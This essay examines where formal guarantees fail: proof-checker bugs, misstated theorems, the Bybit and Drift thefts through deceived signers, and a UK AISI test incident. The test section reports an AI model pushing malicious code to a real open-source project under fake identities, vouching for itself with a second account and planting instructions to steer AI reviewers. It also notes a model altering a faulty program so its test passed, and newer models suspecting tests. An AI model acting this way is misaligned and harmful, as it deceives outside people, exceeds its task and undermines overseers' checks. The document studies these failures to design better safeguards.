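Some false proofs can pass without a flaw in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical short proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The company used GPT-5.6 to find the flaw, which was in a function that cuts pieces out of text. A December 2025 release of Isabelle, the checker behind seL4's main proofs, could accept a project containing "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished proof, because of a confusion between two settings. The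 developers replaced that release in January, as Makarius (2026) announced in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*.

Other proof checkers have such bugs too. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 83 reports of proofs of False in Agda, 74 of which developers had closed. Yet these bugs seem to have done little damage in honest use. Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, wrote in a discussion with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues that he had never seen a soundness bug in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many pieces spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

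Paulson's experience is good evidence about mathematicians who want their theorems to be true, and so have no reason to build an expression that one kernel ignores and another misreads. Rewarding an AI system for every accepted proof gives it an incentive to build one, and the exploits of 2026 show that current models can do this kind of work.

### Theorems with the wrong statement

Mathematicians now depend on Lean for results that few people could check by hand. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. Readers who trust Lean can skip the proof and check only the statement of the theorem, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

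noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release with a file that lists its twelve main results and where to find each formal statement. Someone checking the translation into Lean can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages, though they also need to check the definitions those statements use. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so AI had done the first review of the translation, which Lean cannot check. Peer review had not yet begun.

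Human-written statements have a mixed record. MiniF2F is a set of 488 competition-style problems that researchers have long used to test AI provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh reported in 2025 that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems. Some formal versions were simpler than the originals, so a prover could get credit for solving an easier problem. The set had been public for years, and developers had good reason to check the problems their systems failed to solve, but much less reason to check the ones they solved.

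A well-known case from November 2025 concerns problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is whether, given several whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of them. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved in Lean that the answer is yes, under a stated condition on the starting numbers. But the formal statement allowed the zeroth power of each number, which is 1, and having several 1s makes it much easier to fill gaps between sums. Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder question in an earlier paper, in which the powers start higher than the zeroth and the starting numbers have no common factor. Aristotle's proof did not settle that question.

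Aristotle proved the formal statement it was given, and Lean correctly confirmed the proof. That statement followed one reading of a later version of the problem, in which Erdős himself left out the condition about common factors and was ambiguous about the 1s. Specialists quickly noticed the difference because they knew the earlier paper. Reviewers of a safety rule for a new technology would have no such literature to compare it with.

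AI systems can also change the problem they are given. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that a language model may rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives an example from software testing. An early version of Gemini was given a deliberately faulty sorting program and told to write a test. It corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported success.

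One reader of that article guards against the danger by writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that they contain only the reader's own "(hopefully random) mistakes" and not errors chosen by an adversary. This is close to the opposite of Tegmark and Omohundro's advice to write specifications with AI assistance. The better choice depends on how far the writer can trust the AI.

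### Accidental and planted errors

Across these records, known errors cluster in specifications, models of the outside world, unverified connecting code and the tools around the checker. They are rare in the parts that a proof covers. A team with limited time should therefore test the assumptions first. Fonseca's group built tools for this, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs the group had found.

A clean record also depends on where people looked for bugs. Yang's random programs contained no text strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so six years of processor time did not test how CompCert handled those. Fonseca and colleagues did not examine the operating system, the core of the verifiers or the hardware.

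Even seL4's record supports only a modest conclusion if one ignores the proof. Suppose that defects came to light at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in 15 years would be:

e^(−15r)

For r = 0.2, or one defect every five years, the probability of fifteen years without a defect is about 5 percent. Fifteen clean years therefore make a higher rate unlikely, but they cannot distinguish a rate of one defect in thirty years from zero. The proof is a much stronger reason than the record to believe that the verified code meets its specification.

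The calculation also assumes that defects appear by chance. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate its specified properties only if a mistake in the code matches one in the specification or the verifier. Accidental mistakes seldom match this way, which helps explain why the verified parts did so well. An adversary, however, can look for a flaw in the verifier and then write code to match it. Kumar's proof matched two unrelated flaws in two checkers, though apparently to expose a bug rather than to do harm.

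AI makes it easier both to find flaws and to exploit them. Defenders used AI to help find most of the Lean flaws of 2026 and repaired them quickly, which left fewer for attackers to exploit. But developers can repair only the flaws that somebody reports, and an attacker who persuaded a maintainer to accept a harmful change would not need to find one.

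## Incidents in which approvers or maintainers were deceived

Thieves already profit by deceiving people instead of attacking the mathematics. In February 2025 and April 2026, they took a total of about $1.7 billion from two cryptocurrency businesses without forging a signature, because authorized approvers signed transactions they did not understand. The wallet and the trading platform involved worked much like provable contracts, since their software carried out whatever enough authorized people had signed. In July 2026, an AI system tried and failed to deceive the maintainer of a public software project.

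### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a reserve of ether in a wallet separate from the one it used for daily business. The reserve wallet was a smart contract that Bybit operated through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used program that requires several people to approve each transaction. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the wallet had six signers, any three of whom could authorize a transaction. Besides making payments, a signed transaction could replace the code that controlled the wallet.

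On February 21, 2025, three signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine internal transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces the deception to the computer of a developer at Safe, Bybit's wallet provider. Lazarus, a North Korean state-sponsored group, had broken into the computer and used it to alter the web page on which signers review transactions. The page showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected but sent their signing devices a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The page worked normally for Safe's other customers, so they had no reason to raise an alarm.

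The wallet's own check passed. Its central rule was roughly this, for any transaction t:

executed(t) ⇒ at least 3 authorized signers have signed t

The attackers' transaction satisfied the rule because it carried three genuine signatures. A proof that the contract enforced the rule would have stayed valid throughout the theft. The rule did not require signers to have seen the transaction they were signing, and a smart contract cannot check what appears on a person's screen. The web page was therefore part of the trusted base. Safe's developer was in effect one of Bybit's maintainers, despite working for another company.

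The attackers took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. They emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or under three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace, and quickly dispersed the money. The DAO's investors were luckier because their attacker could not withdraw the ether while people debated the fork. Cryptocurrency holders also have nothing like the federal insurance that protects American bank deposits, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

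Careful signers might have noticed the swap on their own devices, some of which can display a transaction independently of the web page. But Rivas and colleagues compared the two signing requests and found them easy to confuse, because the important parts were long strings of characters that no person can read. The clearest sign of the swap was a field set to 1 instead of 0. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with the same value in January, so even a signer who spotted the 1 could have thought it harmless. Rivas and colleagues criticize the signers for trusting the web page, but they also tell designers to expect signers to do so. The experiments on people reading short formulas support this advice.

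Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire* reports that Safe rebuilt and reconfigured its entire infrastructure. Safe also added a check that a signature matches the proposed transaction before its servers pass the proposal on, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the new version rejects mismatches. This closes a gap that the attackers used, but it does not make the display trustworthy, because whoever controls the web page can change anything on it. Coinspeaker also reports Safe's claim that its smart contracts and front-end services remained uncompromised. The claim is right about the contracts but hard to reconcile with a web page that deceived its users. As with the cryptographic libraries, the accuracy of such a claim depends largely on which parts of the product the developer includes.

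Rivas and colleagues suggest a more thorough remedy, a contract built for Bybit's needs that can make ordinary transfers and nothing else. Such a contract would have no instruction for replacing its own code, so no number of signatures could hand it over. An altered web page could still change the recipient of a transfer, but a plain transfer is short enough for a device to display legibly. They also propose a separate service that compares transactions with a predefined policy. Building such a policy into the contract itself would give a stronger rule:

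executed(t) ⇒ at least 3 authorized signers have signed t, and t is a transfer to a listed address

An outsider would then gain nothing by deceiving the signers, as long as every listed address belonged to Bybit. But Bybit would sometimes need to add an address, and attackers would target whoever approves additions. A mandatory delay of several days before a new address took effect would at least give someone time to notice a fraudulent one.

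### Drift, April 2026

The thieves who robbed Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, spent about six months getting to know the people they deceived, whereas the Bybit attackers never had to talk to the signers. CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* relays Drift's own account that the operation began around October 2025 at a major cryptocurrency conference. The attackers met Drift's contributors in person, kept in touch by text message and pretended to be building products that would connect to the platform.

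A Security Council of five people held administrative power over Drift, and any two of them could use it. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* explains that the attackers induced two members to sign transactions in advance without realizing that the transactions would transfer this power. On April 1, 2026, the attackers executed those transactions and took over the platform. They then used a token they had invented as collateral and drained about $280 million, according to Drift's statement in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The security firm BlockSec (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million.

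The signatures were genuine. Aviatrix, another security firm, notes that the attackers did not exploit a vulnerability in Drift's smart contracts or steal any of the secret phrases that restore access to a wallet. The platform accepted commands from its new administrators as it had from the previous ones.

Accounts differ on how the attackers fooled the two members. Halborn's *Explained* describes transactions with hidden approvals, while BlockSec considers both phishing and misleading requests to sign possible. Drift's account adds that malicious software had exposed contributors' devices. If that software changed what the members saw, they were in the same position as Bybit's signers. Otherwise, they saw the real transaction and misunderstood it, and a plain sentence such as "this gives away control of Drift" might have stopped the attack.

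The attack also depended on old approvals remaining valid. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after it is prepared, but an optional feature lets people sign one in advance and keeps it valid indefinitely. BlockSec calls the short expiry an implicit safety layer, which the advance signatures bypassed. Without the 90-second limit, a deceiver can collect two people's signatures at different times and choose when to use them, rather than having to mislead both at almost the same moment and act at once. The designs for AI chips in which each version of the rules expires after a few months would not prevent this by themselves, because the signatures on a proposed change need an expiry date too.

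A delay before any transfer of administrative power would have helped more, because the other three council members, and anyone else watching the public ledger, could have seen the pending transfer and objected. If the council can't waive the expiry or the delay, a proof can show that both will be enforced whatever the council members believe, but it can't show that anyone will be watching the ledger.

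A higher threshold would have made the attack harder, though probably by less than if the members had judged independently. People who meet a friendly business partner at a conference tend to vouch for that partner to colleagues, so deceiving one member can make the next easier to deceive.

Drift's first public statement described "a novel attack involving durable nonces", the feature that keeps advance signatures valid. The six-month deception came out later, so someone classifying the case on the first day might have called it a software problem.

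### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

In both thefts, people deceived other people. The clearest case of an AI system trying to deceive an approver comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. Developers do not offer these models to the public under either condition.

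In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organizations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, the task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts Anthropic's reconstruction of what followed. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that it could get into the simulated network through a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and jointly edit software. The project's developers had no connection to the test. Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code and wrote to the maintainers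 posing as a human contributor.

The maintainers could accept or refuse the change. An outside developer used an isolated environment to run other code that the model had uploaded, then warned the maintainers that this code was malicious. Mythos 5 then used a second fake account to vouch for the change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model also excused the problems a reviewer had found as an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them and tried to put the malicious code back. It was still pressing the maintainers when the run reached its length limit. They never accepted the change, and the institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

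People were the safeguard that worked here, but UK AISI warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The second account is especially worrying for meta-contracts that rely on votes. Volunteers who maintain public software often have little information except what other contributors say, and agreement among several strangers looks like independent evidence. An AI system can produce such agreement with almost no effort, so a voting rule is only as reliable as its method of confirming that each voter is a different person.

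Replacing human reviewers with software would not remove the risk of deception. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of eight other runs Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer. The tests of tools like claimcheck did not include planted instructions.

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. The institute concludes that the model acted to complete its task, and that the faulty instructions only partly explain its behavior, because in some runs it behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. An assistant with a hard assignment and access to the approver can therefore be an adversary in the sense of the earlier arguments, even without a secret long-term aim.

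### Clearer rules and newer models

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer rules would have stopped Mythos 5. At the institute, they replayed the run with a simulated internet, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. Yet when they stopped to question it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

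They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt rather than a summary, which may have weakened it. The mismatch between the model's answers and actions still matters to approvers, who might reasonably try to vet an AI system by asking whether it considers a plan acceptable.

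Anthropic's replays suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than to stop once it had begun. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the run, but in only 13 percent after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might come to harm. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped by itself 2 percent of the time, or 5 percent when the record made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not previously seen a model use this kind of deception on real people.

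Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each of which offered an opportunity to attack someone outside the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so far less often, with Mythos 5.1 trying in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included statements that the results it was getting were fabricated.

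Anthropic suggests that its models may have improved because of better training. Järviniemi and colleagues can't confirm this, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would have the same low rate as one that had improved, so the lower rates give an approver limited reassurance.

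The reasons models gave for holding back are more useful to someone designing safeguards. Opus 5.5 and the other newer models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, when it did not attack, mostly cited practical obstacles. Such obstacles work regardless of a model's goals or beliefs, which is also the main attraction of provable contracts. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen.

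A rule that cut the simulated network off from the internet would have protected the maintainers completely. The institute chose to allow access because models need to download tools and because the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models. Nobody deceived the people who approved this access, but the institute admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Displays, quorums and fixed limits

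The three cases respond differently to the obvious remedies. The table assumes that everything else about each incident stayed the same.

| Remedy | Bybit | Drift | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable display that the attacker does not control | Probably enough | Probably enough, if the members would have recognized a transfer of control | Little help, since reviewers could already read the code |
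| More signatures | Little help if all signers use the same web page | Some help | Some help, if the reviewers are real and independent |
| A limit or delay that approvers cannot waive | Enough to prevent the loss of control | Enough, if somebody used the delay to object | Enough, if the limit cut off the internet |

Independent checking mattered more than the number of approvers. Even if Bybit had required all six signers to approve, the attackers could have shown them all the same false page. One signer who read the transaction with a different program on a different computer might have exposed the attackers. In the UK AISI case, the outside developer had no vote but made this kind of independent check, running the code to see what it did instead of relying on the contributor's description.

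Fixed limits do best in the table because they do not depend on anyone noticing anything. They also have the largest drawbacks. If Bybit's wallet had had no instruction for changing its code, the signers could not have upgraded it, even to repair a fault. The institute can't measure what a model would do with the internet if it never allows access. Someone has to decide which powers are worth giving up. The right limits are easy to identify after an attack, but a specification writer has to think of them in advance.

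Of these remedies, only the fixed limit would stop an adversary who showed approvers exactly what they were signing and persuaded them that it was a good idea. Suppose the attackers had convinced Drift's entire council that handing over control was a sensible business arrangement. A perfect display would have confirmed that the transaction did what the members wanted, and they would have approved it unanimously. A waiting period would have helped only if an outsider had changed their minds. Wei Dai describes this danger with the fortress owner. In all three incidents here, the attacker instead hid what the transaction or code would do. The evidence that AI can persuade people openly comes from the persuasion experiments, where much less was at stake.

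### Deceptions that stay out of the record

These cases can't be used to estimate how often approvers fall for a deception, because nobody has counted the attempts. A signer who gets suspicious and refuses a request seldom makes the news, so successful deceptions are overrepresented among known incidents. Bybit and Drift became public because each lost a large sum on a ledger that anyone can read. Two successful thefts would mean a success rate of 4 percent if there were 50 serious attempts, but 0.04 percent if there were 5,000.

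The record also lacks successful deceptions that nobody has discovered. People notice a theft when the money disappears, but a weakened safety rule might go unnoticed until somebody exploited it. Even the UK AISI case was discovered partly by luck. No one had set up monitoring of the test itself, but the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. The institute has since begun auditing its past tests for similar conduct it may have missed.

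Its count of 10 runs in 122 is better evidence than a collection of news stories, because the investigators also reviewed the uneventful runs. But it measures how often models misbehaved under permissive conditions, not how often approvers are deceived, and the maintainers' refusal is a single result. The missing rate hardly matters for judging a claim that a guarantee holds whatever people are led to believe, because Bybit and Drift are enough to show that a quorum of authorized people can sign away what they are protecting. An institution deciding how much to rely on its own approvers does need the rate. It could plant faults to estimate the rate and train its approvers, though the estimate would cover only the kinds of deception that its testers could devise.
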